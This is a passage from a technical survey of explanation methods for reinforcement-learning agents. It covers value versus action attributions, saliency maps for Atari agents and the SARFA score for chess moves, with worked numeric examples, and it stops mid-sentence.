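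We can do the same to the driving agent with a potential of 10 when there is fuel in the tank. The Q-values of left, stay and right become 0, −3 and 0.5, with or without fuel, so the fuel's score for Q(right) falls from 10 to 0. If we also add a potential of 3 when there is a car ahead, the car's score for Q(right) becomes −3. By choosing the potential, we can give either feature any score without changing what the agent does in any state.

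An observer might not be able to tell the two agents apart even by watching them learn. Wiewiora (2011) compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Q-values higher by Φ(s). Their Q-values differ by Φ(s) throughout learning, but both make the same updates and, for a broad class of policies, behave the same way.

The Q-attributions are still accurate. The original agent and the shaped agent predict different totals of points, and the attributions reflect that. But if two agents always act alike, a difference between their attributions cannot be a reason for how they act.

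Contrasts can also change while the policy stays the same. Suppose the driving agent loses 5 points whenever it moves left with fuel in the tank. Moving left was never its best action, so its policy does not change. But the contrast between right and left is now 5.5 with fuel and 0.5 without, so the fuel scores 5 for that contrast instead of 0. Ng and colleagues proved that, when nothing is known about the environment, the only reward changes sure to preserve the best policy are potential-based shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number. The penalty in this example preserves the policy because we know that moving left is never best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies. An attribution of a contrast ignores shifts common to all actions, but it still explains the agent's values and not just its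 behaviour.

### When the value is the right thing to explain

Attributing the state value is the right tool when a person wants to know why an agent rates a situation as good or dangerous. Suppose the driving agent's predicted return drops from 10.5 to 0.5 because the tank is empty, and an operator asks why it dropped. The fuel's score of 10 identifies the cause, but the contrasts in the table would not help because they all give the fuel a score of 0.

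The state value also gives a sensible measure of how much the car ahead affects the agent's prospects. The car lowers the Q-value of staying by 4, but its score is only −0.5 because the agent can avoid most of that loss by moving right. Attributing the Q-value of moving right would give the car a score of 0, since that Q-value already assumes that the agent gets out of the way. So when features are scored by removal, the state value is a better target than the chosen action's Q-value even for measuring effects on the agent's prospects.

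In Wang and colleagues' maps for the driving game Enduro, the value stream was sensitive to the horizon, where new cars appear, and to the score on the screen. When there were no cars just in front, the advantage stream was sensitive to little, because the agent's choice of action hardly mattered. A person checking whether the agent had learned to anticipate traffic would learn more from the value map.

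State values also matter for earlier choices. Suppose the driving agent reached its present position from a fork in the road, where only one branch passed a petrol station. Both branches lead to the same place with the same car ahead, but the agent arrives with fuel only if it takes the branch with the station. The state value on arrival is 10.5 with fuel and 0.5 without. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no rewards on the way, the contrast between the branches is 0.9 × (10.5 − 0.5) = 9. The difference in fuel fully explains the choice at the fork, although fuel has no bearing on the lane change.

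In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues said that attributions of a value function do not meaningfully relate to an agent's performance or behaviour. Their later paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), includes these attributions in a framework that separates three things to explain: the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. In their example, a car follows road signs that each show a direction and a distance. At the first junction the sign points right, but the routes to the left and right are equally long. The direction on the sign explains why the car turns right, but has no effect on the length of the journey. The distance on the sign helps an observer predict that length, even if the car ignores it. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains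 the same three things.

### Four questions about a choice

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that researchers often propose explanation methods without defining what the methods are meant to explain. A single decision by a Q-learning agent raises at least four distinct questions.

Attributing the state value to the input features explains why the agent rates the state as it does. In the driving example, the fuel gets an attribution of 10 and the car −0.5.

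To explain why the agent took an action, we need a target that compares that action with all the others. One candidate is the mean-baseline advantage, for which the car scores 1.33 and the fuel 0. It is the average contrast between the chosen action and every available action, including itself, so it depends on which other actions are available. The car scores 4 in the contrast with staying and 0 in the contrasts with the other two actions, which gives an average of 1.33. If the agent had 18 actions and the car affected only one of them, the car's score would be 0.22. Another candidate is the probability of the action, which Beechey and colleagues use to explain behaviour. For a greedy agent, the probability of moving right drops from 1 to 0 when we remove the car and stays at 1 when we remove the fuel.

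To explain why the agent took one action rather than another, we have to explain the contrast between the two. Rachum and colleagues use the example of a burned barn to show why the alternative matters. The barn burned partly because there was oxygen in it, but that doesn't explain why it burned when others nearby did not. Likewise, the fuel in the driving example doesn't explain why the agent chose one action over the other.

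The explanation for a choice depends on the alternative it is compared with. Yin, Potyka and colleagues give an example in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026), a paper on networks of arguments that support or attack one another. If a system classifies an animal as a zebra, its stripes explain why it is not a horse, and its plant diet explains why it is not a tiger. In the chess position, removing a black pawn on c6 raises the value of moving the bishop to b4 but not the value of moving it to b6. Puri and colleagues consider the pawn irrelevant to the move to b6, but it helps explain why the bishop did not go to b4 instead.

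Yin and colleagues also ask how to combine the scores for two options into a score for the contrast between them. They require, among other things, that swapping the options reverses the sign, and that the score for a over b equals the score for a over some third option plus the score for that option over b. They prove that, in their setting, subtraction is the only rule that meets their requirements. In the car example, the score of 4 for right over stay is the sum of 0 for right over left and 4 for left over stay. For an agent with 18 actions, 17 contrasts are enough to work out all 153 pairs.

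Comparing right with the runner-up, left, which has a value of 10, gives both features a score of zero, because the half-point difference between the two actions doesn't depend on the features. The car matters only in the comparison with staying, which is currently the worst of the three actions, even though the runner-up may seem the natural alternative to pick.

To find out what would change the action, we have to change the input and see what the agent does. Removing the car makes it stay, and so does moving the car far enough away to bring c below 0.125. Contrast scores from removal can predict the effect of removing a feature, because removal puts another action ahead of the chosen one exactly when the feature's score for that contrast is larger than the contrast. The car scores 4 for right over stay and the contrast is 3.5, so removing it puts staying ahead by 0.5. If staying were worth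 0.8 less whether or not the car was there, the car would still score 4, but the contrast would be 4.3, so removing the car would not change the action.

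## Saliency maps of action values, state values and policies

Saliency maps of game-playing agents can be computed from a Q-value, a state value, the probability of an action, or a hidden layer that feeds several outputs. The maps look much alike, but they differ in how strongly they highlight a feature like the fuel in the driving example, which raises every Q-value by the same amount and has no effect on the choice.

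### Gradients of a Q-value

The simplest map for a Q-learning agent shows the gradient of the chosen action's Q-value with respect to each pixel. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew one for an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, but it showed a vague bright region and they could not tell from it why the agent went right. Sundar (2018), in *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, applied two refinements from image classification to the chosen action's Q-value. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, and Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the outputs of the last layer of image filters.

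Sundar wanted to explain why a network chose an action, but for a greedy agent, all three methods give the same map as they would for the state value. In the driving example, the plain gradient is 10 for the fuel and 0 for the car.

Researchers still use gradients of this kind. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks pixels by the size of a Q-value's gradient and masks all but the top ones, to help an agent learn which parts of an image matter. The gradient doesn't separate pixels that affect the state's value from pixels that affect the choice of action, but this does little harm here because both are worth keeping. For example, a fuel gauge is worth leaving unmasked even if it never affects which of two lanes the agent chooses.

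### Gradients of the two dueling streams

A dueling network has separate outputs for value and advantage, so it allows two maps. Wang and colleagues computed these quantities for each pixel:

Value map: | gradient of V(s) |

Advantage map: | gradient of A(s,a*) |, where a* is the action with the highest output in the advantage stream

Wang and colleagues published saliency maps for two moments in the driving game Enduro. In the first, the road just ahead is clear, and the advantage map is nearly empty while the value map highlights the horizon and the score. In the second, a car is immediately in front, and the advantage map highlights it. They concluded that the advantage stream responds to the screen mainly when a collision is near.

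The two maps only partly separate value from choice. The network used the mean version of the last layer, so its value stream outputs the average Q-value. If such a network had learned the driving agent's Q-values exactly, the gradient of its value stream with respect to the car would be −1.33. The gradient of the highest Q-value would be 0, because the car only affects the Q-value of staying in the lane. The value map would therefore highlight the car even though it doesn't affect a greedy agent's expected return.

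The advantage map has the opposite problem, because the formula differentiates the stream's raw output, which includes an arbitrary offset. If all three raw advantages contained an extra 2g, the fuel would have a gradient of 2 in the map.

Two frames illustrate the idea well, but they are weak evidence for a general pattern. Wang and colleagues chose the frames themselves and reported no measurements over a larger set. The frames also differ in more than the agent's need to steer. A nearby car is large and has sharp edges, which could affect a gradient map whatever the network had learned. A better test would be to add up the gradient that falls on the cars, the road and the score in many frames, with and without a car ahead, and then paint out the cars to see whether the ranking of the actions changes.

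Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, made a similar comparison with measurements. They used actor-critic agents, in which the *actor* gives the probability π(a|s) of each action and the *critic* estimates the state value. They computed the gradient of the critic's estimate for the value map and of log π(a|s) for the policy map. The actor's probabilities come from applying a softmax to raw scores called *logits*, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. A feature that shifts all the logits by the same amount therefore scores zero in the policy map, however much it affects the value map.

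Trumpp and colleagues used Starpilot, a space shooter with small, fast projectiles. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and measured the share of pixels below 0.1, averaged over every frame of five episodes. Value maps covered large parts of the scene at every image resolution. In policy maps for a network that averages each filter's output over the whole image, the share of pixels below 0.1 rose from about 0.72 at 64 by 64 pixels to 0.82 at 112 by 112. The remaining pixels mostly showed the agent's ship, nearby enemies and projectiles.

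This supports the idea that value maps are broad and policy maps narrow, but in the other network they tested, which had a standard design, the policy maps stayed diffuse even at high resolution. So the network, as well as the target, affects how narrow a map is. The rescaling also removes the information that Wang and colleagues relied on for the empty road, because stretching a map that is faint everywhere to the full range makes it look as strong as any other.

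### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, thought gradient maps of agents were generally poor, partly because a gradient can point towards images that would never occur in the game. They blurred one small part of the screen at a time instead:

new frame = I × (1 − M) + B × M

Here I is the original frame, B is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at one point and fades with distance. The multiplications are pixel by pixel. Blurring the ball in Pong spreads out its pixels, so the agent is less certain where the ball is. The frames were 80 by 80 pixels, and scoring every fifth pixel in each direction was enough, so each map needed 256 blurred frames.

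The agents were actor-critic agents, and each blur gives two scores. If z and V are the logits and the state value for the original frame, and z′ and V′ those for the blurred one, then

policy score = ½ × sum over actions of (z_a − z′_a)²

value score = ½ × (V − V′)²

Because of the squares, the scores show how much a region matters but not in which direction.

The two maps generally highlighted very different regions. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien when the agent began to aim at it, and the critic's map highlighted it later, when the shot was about to earn points. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the actor's map came to highlight the ball and paddle during training, while the critic's map came to highlight the corner of the wall where a tunnel would let the ball bounce behind the bricks and score quickly.

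Greydanus and colleagues' Enduro agent did not fit the pattern in Wang and colleagues' two frames. Its policy map highlighted the distant mountains rather than the car it should have been avoiding. The agent played worse than humans, and Greydanus and colleagues guessed it was using the mountains to navigate. Distant scenery can evidently affect an agent's choices as well as its estimates of state value.

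Low scores are hard to interpret because blurring affected only the current frame, while the agents had a memory that carried information over from earlier frames. In Pong, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle while the ball was approaching. Greydanus and colleagues argued that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves against a predictable opponent, so it hardly needed to track the ball. But the agent may have been using the ball's position and speed from memory, in which case blurring one frame would change little. Changing the opponent's behaviour or the ball's path would help distinguish these explanations.

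### Hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues also tested their method on a feature they had planted. They added a row of pixels at the top of each frame that showed which action a strong expert agent gave the highest probability. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices from these frames. They trained control agents the same way, but with random pixels in that row. After 3 million frames, both kinds of agent scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

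In all three games tested, the saliency maps distinguished agents with useful hints from control agents. As Greydanus and colleagues expected, agents with useful hints relied on the hint pixels, while control agents had to rely on the game itself.

*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) points out that this was the only case where Greydanus and colleagues could check a map against a known answer. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console as a program that matches a standard emulator exactly on 64 games and provides gradients. Researchers can use it to check explanations of how the joystick or a byte of game code affects the screen, but it does not supply known answers about what happens inside an agent's network.

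The hint pixels only partly test whether a map explains a choice. A useful hint favours one action over the others, and a random hint is useless for both the forecast and the choice. Neither is like the fuel, which matters a great deal for the forecast but not at all for the choice. The planted pixels could test this case by showing how many bonus points the agent will receive whatever it does. A good map of the state value would highlight those pixels, while a good map of the choice would leave them dark.

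Thirty-one students then watched videos of a Breakout agent with useful hints and one with random hints, first without saliency maps and then with them. The question was which agent had the more robust strategy:

| | Can't tell | Agent with useful hints | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video and map | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The control agent is the better answer, since the other agent relies on its hints. The number of students who chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18 after they saw the maps. When asked what the agent with useful hints mainly looked at, 67.7% said the ball before seeing the maps, and 67.7% said the hint pixels afterwards. All the students saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched them twice, so some of the improvement could come from a second viewing. A second viewing is unlikely to explain the switch from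 the ball to the hint pixels, though.

### The policy formula applied to Q-values

A Q-learning agent outputs one Q-value per action instead of logits, and these Q-values can easily replace the logits in the policy formula. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* tested the blurring method on DQN agents, along with a version that blacks out circles instead of blurring them.

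Replacing logits with Q-values changes what the score measures. The policy formula is sensitive to the common level of the logits. Greydanus and colleagues could have avoided this sensitivity by comparing action probabilities, but logits gave sharper maps. An actor's training gives no signal about the common level of its logits, so there is no particular reason for that level to follow anything in the game, whereas the common level of Q-values follows the return the agent expects.

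In the driving example, removing the fuel lowers all three Q-values by 10, so the score is ½ × (10² + 10² + 10²) = 150. Removing the car changes the Q-value of staying by 4 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the score is ½ × 4² = 8. The map would show the fuel as almost 19 times as important as the car, even though only the car affects the choice.

We can see where the 150 comes from by splitting the changes in the Q-values into their average and the differences from that average. If d_a is the change for action a, d̄ is the average change and n is the number of actions, then

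½ × sum of d_a² = ½ × n × d̄² + ½ × sum of (d_a − d̄)²

The first term on the right is the effect on the common level, and it grows with the number of actions. The second is the effect on the differences between actions. For the fuel, the two terms are 150 and 0. For the car, they are 2.67 and 5.33. Subtracting the average change before squaring leaves only the second term:

| Score in the driving example | Fuel | Car |
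|---|---|---|
| Policy formula, using the Q-values | 150 | 8 |
| Same formula, average change subtracted | 0 | 5.33 |
| Value formula, using the highest Q-value | 50 | 0.125 |

Without the subtraction, the policy formula ranks the two features in the same order as the value formula does.

In a real game the imbalance could be much larger. Wang and colleagues' Seaquest agent had an average state value of about 15, an average action gap of about 0.04 and 18 actions. A feature that moves every Q-value by 0.15, or 1% of the state value, would score ½ × 18 × 0.15² = 0.2. A feature that raises only the second-best action by 0.05, enough to make it the best in an average state, would score 0.00125. The second feature would appear about 160 times fainter than the first, even though it is the one that changes the agent's action.

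### Object saliency

Li and colleagues proposed a map of whole objects because people find these easier to read than pixels. A program finds the objects on the screen by comparing it with template images. It then paints over each object in turn with the background colour and recomputes the Q-value of the chosen action:

w = Q(s,a) − Q(s without the object, a)

Li and colleagues call an object "good" if its w is positive, which means that the object raises the return the agent expects from its action, and "bad" if its w is negative.

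Sundar offers some support for working with objects. Using a standard attack on neural networks, Sundar added faint noise to frames of Freeway and Space Invaders to change the agent's action. In one frame of Freeway, the noise changed the action from "up" to "down". As Sundar reduced the amount of noise allowed, the noise stopped falling on the background and fell only on the objects. This suggests that the network's choices were most sensitive to the objects, but it does not mean that the drop in one Q-value is the right way to score objects.

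Object saliency is the removal score for Q(right) from the driving example, so the fuel scores 10 and the car 0. The sign of the score shows whether an object is good or bad for the agent's prospects, but not whether the object favours the action. Suppose Pac-Man goes right to get away from a ghost. The ghost is the reason for going right, but its score is negative if it still makes the escape route somewhat dangerous and zero if the escape is perfectly safe.

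One of the Ms. Pac-Man examples shows when the method works. Li and colleagues compared an ordinary Double DQN agent with a version that also receives object positions as input. In 1,000 states from a human's game, the two chose the same action 98% of the time. In one state where they differed, Pac-Man was just to the right of a ghost. The ordinary agent went left, towards the ghost, and its map highlighted a bean beyond the ghost but not the ghost itself. A map of Q(left) is informative here because it can explain why the agent did not treat going left as dangerous.

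The other agent went right, and its map highlighted the ghost. Li and colleagues took this to mean that it had recognised the ghost and run away. But the map shows only that the ghost affects the Q-value of going right. To show that the agent was running away, they would also need to know how much the ghost lowers the Q-value of going left.

Iyer, Li and colleagues, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, tested these maps on 40 people. In the first task, participants watched a five-second clip of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether three frames of object saliency came from it. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half to 65.5% in the second. People can therefore relate the maps to the game to some extent.

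In the second task, participants had to predict Pac-Man's next move. After the clip, half of them saw three ordinary screenshots and half saw the corresponding maps. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, not a significant difference. The results varied a lot between the ten test situations, with the map group doing better in two and the screenshot group in one. In one of the situations that favoured the maps, Pac-Man had a cherry to its left and dots below. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected it to go for the cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would go down for the dots.

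Iyer and colleagues suggested that short training and the group setting may have hurt the map group's performance. These participants also had no screenshots beside their maps, so they could not easily identify each object. The maps are also limited for this task because a prediction requires comparing the available moves, and each map explains the Q-value of only one.

Sundar also claimed that object saliency can show how agents with different designs have learned different value functions. This claim is closer to what the formula measures.

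### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with an output of the network and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, according to how much each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels:

R_i = sum over j of ( q_ij / sum of q_kj over all k ) × R_j

R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and q_ij measures how much neuron i in the layer below contributed to neuron j. The method preserves total relevance, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the output. If the best action has a Q-value of 15, the pixels' relevance adds up to 15, even if the second-best action has a Q-value of 14.96. Most of the map therefore reflects what the two actions have in common.

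Saulières describes a version for agents that follows only the most active neuron in each layer of image filters. The resulting maps are more compact but still explain the same output.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used relevance propagation to follow agents through training. They define attention as the relevance that falls on each kind of object, such as the ball or the bricks, averaged over a fixed set of 50 inputs. They start from the network's whole output, find the neurons in the last hidden layer that account for 90% of the relevance, and trace these back to the screen.

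For a DQN, the whole output is the full set of Q-values, and their sum contains the common level once for each action. In the driving example, the sum is 30g − 4c + 1.5, so fuel would dominate the attribution. They also studied two actor-critic algorithms, A2C and PPO, whose actor and critic share the last hidden layer. The attention scores therefore do not separate value from choice for either kind of agent. When they repeated the analysis with gradients and blurring, they measured effects on the hidden layer, which has the same limitation.

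The algorithms differed greatly in Breakout. Early in training, all the agents shifted attention from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and the paddle, before their performance had noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share of attention rose to about 60% for DQN and a variant called QR-DQN, but stayed at about 20% for A2C and PPO.

One possible explanation is that a DQN has to predict future points, and the remaining bricks show how many points are left. If so, the bricks might matter for the prediction but have little effect on where to move the paddle. Beylier and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but two of their experiments are relevant.

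First, they changed the colour of the bricks and let the trained agents play. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all of their score at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The bricks' appearance therefore affected what the DQN and QR-DQN agents did, but it may not have been a reason for their usual choices. When actions have similar predicted values, an unfamiliar colour could change their ranking by shifting each value by a slightly different amount.

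Second, they varied the size of the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which a DQN learns. The bricks' share was about 60% with large buffers and about 25% with small ones, the latter close to that of the actor-critic agents. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with the new colour. Agents with large and small buffers all had to forecast points, so forecasting alone cannot explain the strong reliance on bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

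Beylier and colleagues looked at choice more directly, using A2C agents. They built versions of Pong with two balls and different rewards, and gave trained agents 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball that had received more attention, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. In one version the second ball earned nothing, but it still received some attention and the agents sometimes went for it.

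## SARFA: saliency for the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) designed Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA), a score that ignores effects common to all actions, such as the fuel's. They wanted to know which pieces mattered to the moves of the chess program AlphaZero, but existing saliency maps either missed important pieces or highlighted irrelevant ones. SARFA uses only an agent's Q-values, so it works with any program that scores its actions.

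### From Q-values to a score

To score a feature, SARFA removes it and recomputes the Q-values. In Atari games, Puri and colleagues blurred one patch of the screen at a time, as Greydanus and colleagues had done. In chess, they removed one piece at a time, except the kings, because a board without a king is illegal. Removing a piece can also make some moves illegal, so they compared only the moves that were legal both before and after the removal. This leaves open how to score the piece that makes the chosen move, because removing that piece makes the move impossible.

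A softmax then turns the Q-values into shares P(a) that add up to 1, with each share proportional to exp(Q(s,a)).

A greedy agent does not pick actions with these probabilities. The shares only express how high each Q-value is compared with the others. If a* is the chosen action, its *specificity* is the amount by which its share falls when the feature goes:

Δp = P(a*) with the feature − P(a*) without it

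To measure *relevance*, Puri and colleagues leave out the chosen action and apply a softmax to the remaining ones. Let R(a) be these shares with the feature present and R′(a) the shares without it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of shares differ, compares them:

D = sum over a ≠ a* of R′(a) × ln( R′(a) / R(a) )

K = 1 / (1 + D)

If the removal leaves the shares of the other actions as they were, D is 0 and K is 1. The more those shares change, the closer K gets to 0. The final score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp:

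score = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The harmonic mean of two positive numbers is at most twice the smaller one, so a feature needs both a high Δp and a high K to score well.

In the driving example, removing the car changes the shares as follows:

| | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions, car present | 0.371 | 0.018 | 0.611 |
| All actions, car removed | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 |
| Without right, car present | 0.953 | 0.047 | |
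| Without right, car removed | 0.269 | 0.731 | |

The share of moving right falls from 0.611 to 0.307, so Δp is 0.304. The last two rows give a D of 1.66 and a K of 0.376, and the car scores 0.336. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* writes the divergence with R and R′ swapped, which would raise the car's score to 0.373, so two implementations of SARFA may not give exactly the same scores.

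The fuel scores 0, as does any feature whose removal changes every Q-value by the same amount b. Adding the same amount to every input of a softmax leaves its outputs unchanged, so Δp = 0, D = 0 and K = 1. The score is therefore 2 × 1 × 0 / (1 + 0) = 0.

In the chess position where white's bishop moves to b6, removing white's queen changes the values of all moves by roughly the same amount, so the queen's score is low but not necessarily zero. White's knight guards b6, so removing it lowers the value of the bishop's move far more than the values of the other moves, and the knight scores high.

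Puri and colleagues also drew maps for the three best moves in another position. A pawn on g7 stood out in the map for a queen move that protected it, but not in the maps for the other two moves. A map of the state value would have been the same for all three moves, so it could not have shown this difference.

### Chess players with and without maps

Puri and colleagues gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty players with ratings between 1600 and 2000, which is roughly the level of a good club player. Each puzzle came either without a map or with one of three kinds:

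| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players did best with SARFA maps, and the other two kinds of map made them worse at solving the puzzles. Puri and colleagues observed that the Greydanus maps often confused players by highlighting pieces irrelevant to the solution.

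They also say that the Iyer maps are marginally better than no map because they highlight few pieces, but in their own results, players with Iyer maps solved 32 percentage points fewer puzzles than players without a map and took about 25 seconds longer. The paper's introduction gives SARFA's advantage over existing approaches as nearly 25% in accuracy and 31% in time, but neither figure matches the difference between SARFA and any single other condition.

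The benefit over showing no map is probably real. Forty players solving fifteen puzzles each would give 600 answers, or about 150 per condition if the split was even. The 16-point difference would then be about three standard errors, although answers from the same player are not fully independent.

But the study measures how useful a map is as a hint. Each puzzle had only one correct move, so highlighting the pieces behind that move gives away part of the solution. This is still a better test than asking people whether a map seems convincing. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) mentions an experiment in which people used saliency maps to judge which concepts were important. They were right only 52% of the time but felt very confident.

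### Agreement with experts

Puri and colleagues also compared the maps directly with human judgement. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each of 100 puzzles, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The labels are public as the *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020).

SARFA matched the experts' choices better than the Greydanus and Iyer methods did. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92, so a randomly chosen piece the experts had marked would score higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one about 92% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The area stayed at 0.92 when Puri and colleagues first removed a random unmarked piece from each board, and when they instead removed a piece that SARFA rated unimportant.

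Using Δp and K together matched the experts better than using either alone, and combining them with the harmonic mean worked better than with the average, the geometric mean or the minimum.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* points out that this tests whether a map agrees with human reasoning, not whether it is faithful to the agent's. The difference matters here because the agent was Stockfish 10, which searches possible continuations and rates the positions with a heuristic, and did not learn its values by reinforcement learning. Pálsson describes Stockfish's classical evaluation as a sum of 13 hand-crafted terms, including material, mobility and king safety.

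Experts and Stockfish work very differently, but they can agree on the important pieces because both are usually right about a puzzle with one solution. If removing white's knight lets black capture the bishop on b6, any strong player or program will value the move less without the knight. The agreement is good evidence that SARFA finds the pieces that make a tactic work, but it is little evidence about Stockfish's search or the 13 terms in its evaluation.

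When an agent makes a good move for a strange reason, a faithful saliency map should differ from what experts would mark. For example, some of Greydanus and colleagues' Atari agents relied on hint pixels at the top of the screen. An expert asked to mark the important parts of the picture would probably choose the ball, so an accurate map would score lower for highlighting the hints.

Puri and colleagues chose a variety of agents to show that SARFA does not depend on how an agent learned. They also drew maps for LeelaZero, a chess agent that did learn by reinforcement learning. The SARFA maps again highlighted the pieces relevant to the move, but Puri and colleagues gave only examples and no measurements for this agent.

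### Features that weaken a rival action

The car ahead affects the driving agent's choice only by lowering the value of staying. A black pawn on c6 has a similar effect in the chess position. Puri and colleagues explain that removing the pawn lowers the share of moving the bishop to b6 only because moving the bishop to b4 becomes more valuable. SARFA's relevance term reduces the saliency of both features.

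The relevance term is meant to leave effects that concern only other actions out of the map for one action. This makes sense if the question is how the bishop's move works, since the pawn plays no part in trapping black's rook and queen. The experts answered much the same question when they marked the pieces that mattered for playing the correct move, which may be why adding the relevance term improved the match with their markings.

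The relevance term makes less sense if the question is why the agent chose this action over another. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes a counterfactual explanation as a change to the input that produces a different decision. Removing the car is such a change, because the driving agent then stays in its lane instead of moving right. The relevance term lowers the car's score even though the car determines which of these two actions the agent takes.

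To see how far this can go, suppose that 0.4 of the Q-value of moving right comes from a third feature, a smooth road surface in the right-hand lane. Without it, moving right would still be worth 10.1 and would still be the best action. Now let the car ahead become more dangerous, so that it takes 10 or 20 off the value of staying instead of 4:

| Reduction in value of staying | Δp of car | K of car | Score of car | Score of road surface |
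|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.304 | 0.376 | 0.336 | 0.179 |
| 10 | 0.315 | 0.143 | 0.197 | 0.178 |
| 20 | 0.315 | 0.070 | 0.114 | 0.178 |

The car's score falls as the car becomes more dangerous. Staying already has almost no share when the car is present, so Δp can hardly rise further, but D keeps growing. In the last row, the road surface scores higher than the car, even though removing the surface doesn't change the agent's choice and removing the car makes it stay.

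The relevance term, K, also does not measure whether a feature affects the value of the chosen action. Both softmaxes ignore changes common to all actions, so adding 4 to the chosen action's value has the same effect on the score as subtracting 4 from the value of every other action. K falls only when the values of the other actions change by different amounts. If the agent could only stay or move right, staying would be the only other action, and the softmax over the other actions would always give it a probability of 1. K would then be 1, and the car's score would not be reduced for affecting the value of staying.

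A chess position may have thirty legal moves, and almost every piece gets in the way of some bad move. A map that highlighted all those pieces would be useless, but Δp is already small for most of them, because a terrible move that becomes slightly less terrible takes hardly any share from the best one. When Δp is much smaller than K, the score is close to 2Δp whatever the exact value of K, so the relevance term does little to filter out these pieces. It matters most when removing a feature has a large effect on the chosen action's share, including when a rival action becomes a serious competitor.

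To explain the agent's choice, it would be more useful to report Δp together with the actions that gained share. When we remove the car, the share of staying rises from 0.018 to 0.506 and the shares of both other actions fall. A reader can see from these changes that the car ruled out staying, which the single score of 0.336 doesn't show.

### Changing the scale of the rewards

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies all Q-values by that number and leaves the best policy unchanged. But it changes the softmax, which depends on the absolute differences between Q-values. Here are the scores for the original driving agent, with the road surface included:

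| Rewards multiplied by | Score of car | Score of road surface |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.336 | 0.179 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.416 |

With small rewards, all three actions have shares close to a third, and removing a feature barely changes them. With large rewards, removing the car cuts the share of moving right by 0.987, but D rises to 30 and K drops to 0.032. The car is the more important feature in the first two rows and the less important one in the last, although all three agents act identically in every state.

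This scale is often chosen for convenience. Chess programs can report values in pawns or in centipawns, which are hundredths of a pawn. If the unit is the pawn, a move with a one-pawn advantage over its rival gets 2.7 times the rival's share. In centipawns, the same advantage is 100 points, and the better move gets practically the whole share. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* scaled its agents' rewards so that the smallest possible reward was 1.

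A deep Q-network with small action gaps has the opposite problem. In Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found an average gap of about 0.04 between the two best of 18 actions. If the other 17 actions were all 0.04 below the best, the best would have a share of only 0.058, and Δp could not exceed that. Even a feature that removed the entire share would score 0.110 with a K of 1 and 0.100 with a K of 0.376, so the relevance term, K, would barely affect the score.

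Dividing the Q-values by the agent's average action gap before the softmax would remove the dependence on units, since rescaling the rewards rescales the gap too. Someone would still have to choose how sharply the softmax should separate the actions, and that choice could change the order of the features.

The scale means something different for the Atari agents in Puri and colleagues' examples. These were Greydanus and colleagues' actor-critic agents, which output logits and a state value instead of Q-values. A softmax of the logits gives the agent's actual action probabilities, so Δp would measure a change in behaviour.

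### Features that count against the choice

Removing a feature can also raise the chosen action's share, which makes Δp negative. Puri and colleagues define the score as a number between 0 and 1, but their formula does not guarantee this, and they give no rule for negative values.

Suppose the left lane is open, and closing it would lower the value of moving left from 10 to 0. The open lane counts against moving right because it provides a good alternative. Closing it raises the share of moving right from 0.611 to 0.971, so Δp is −0.360. The remaining share shifts from left to stay, which gives a K of 0.248. The score is then

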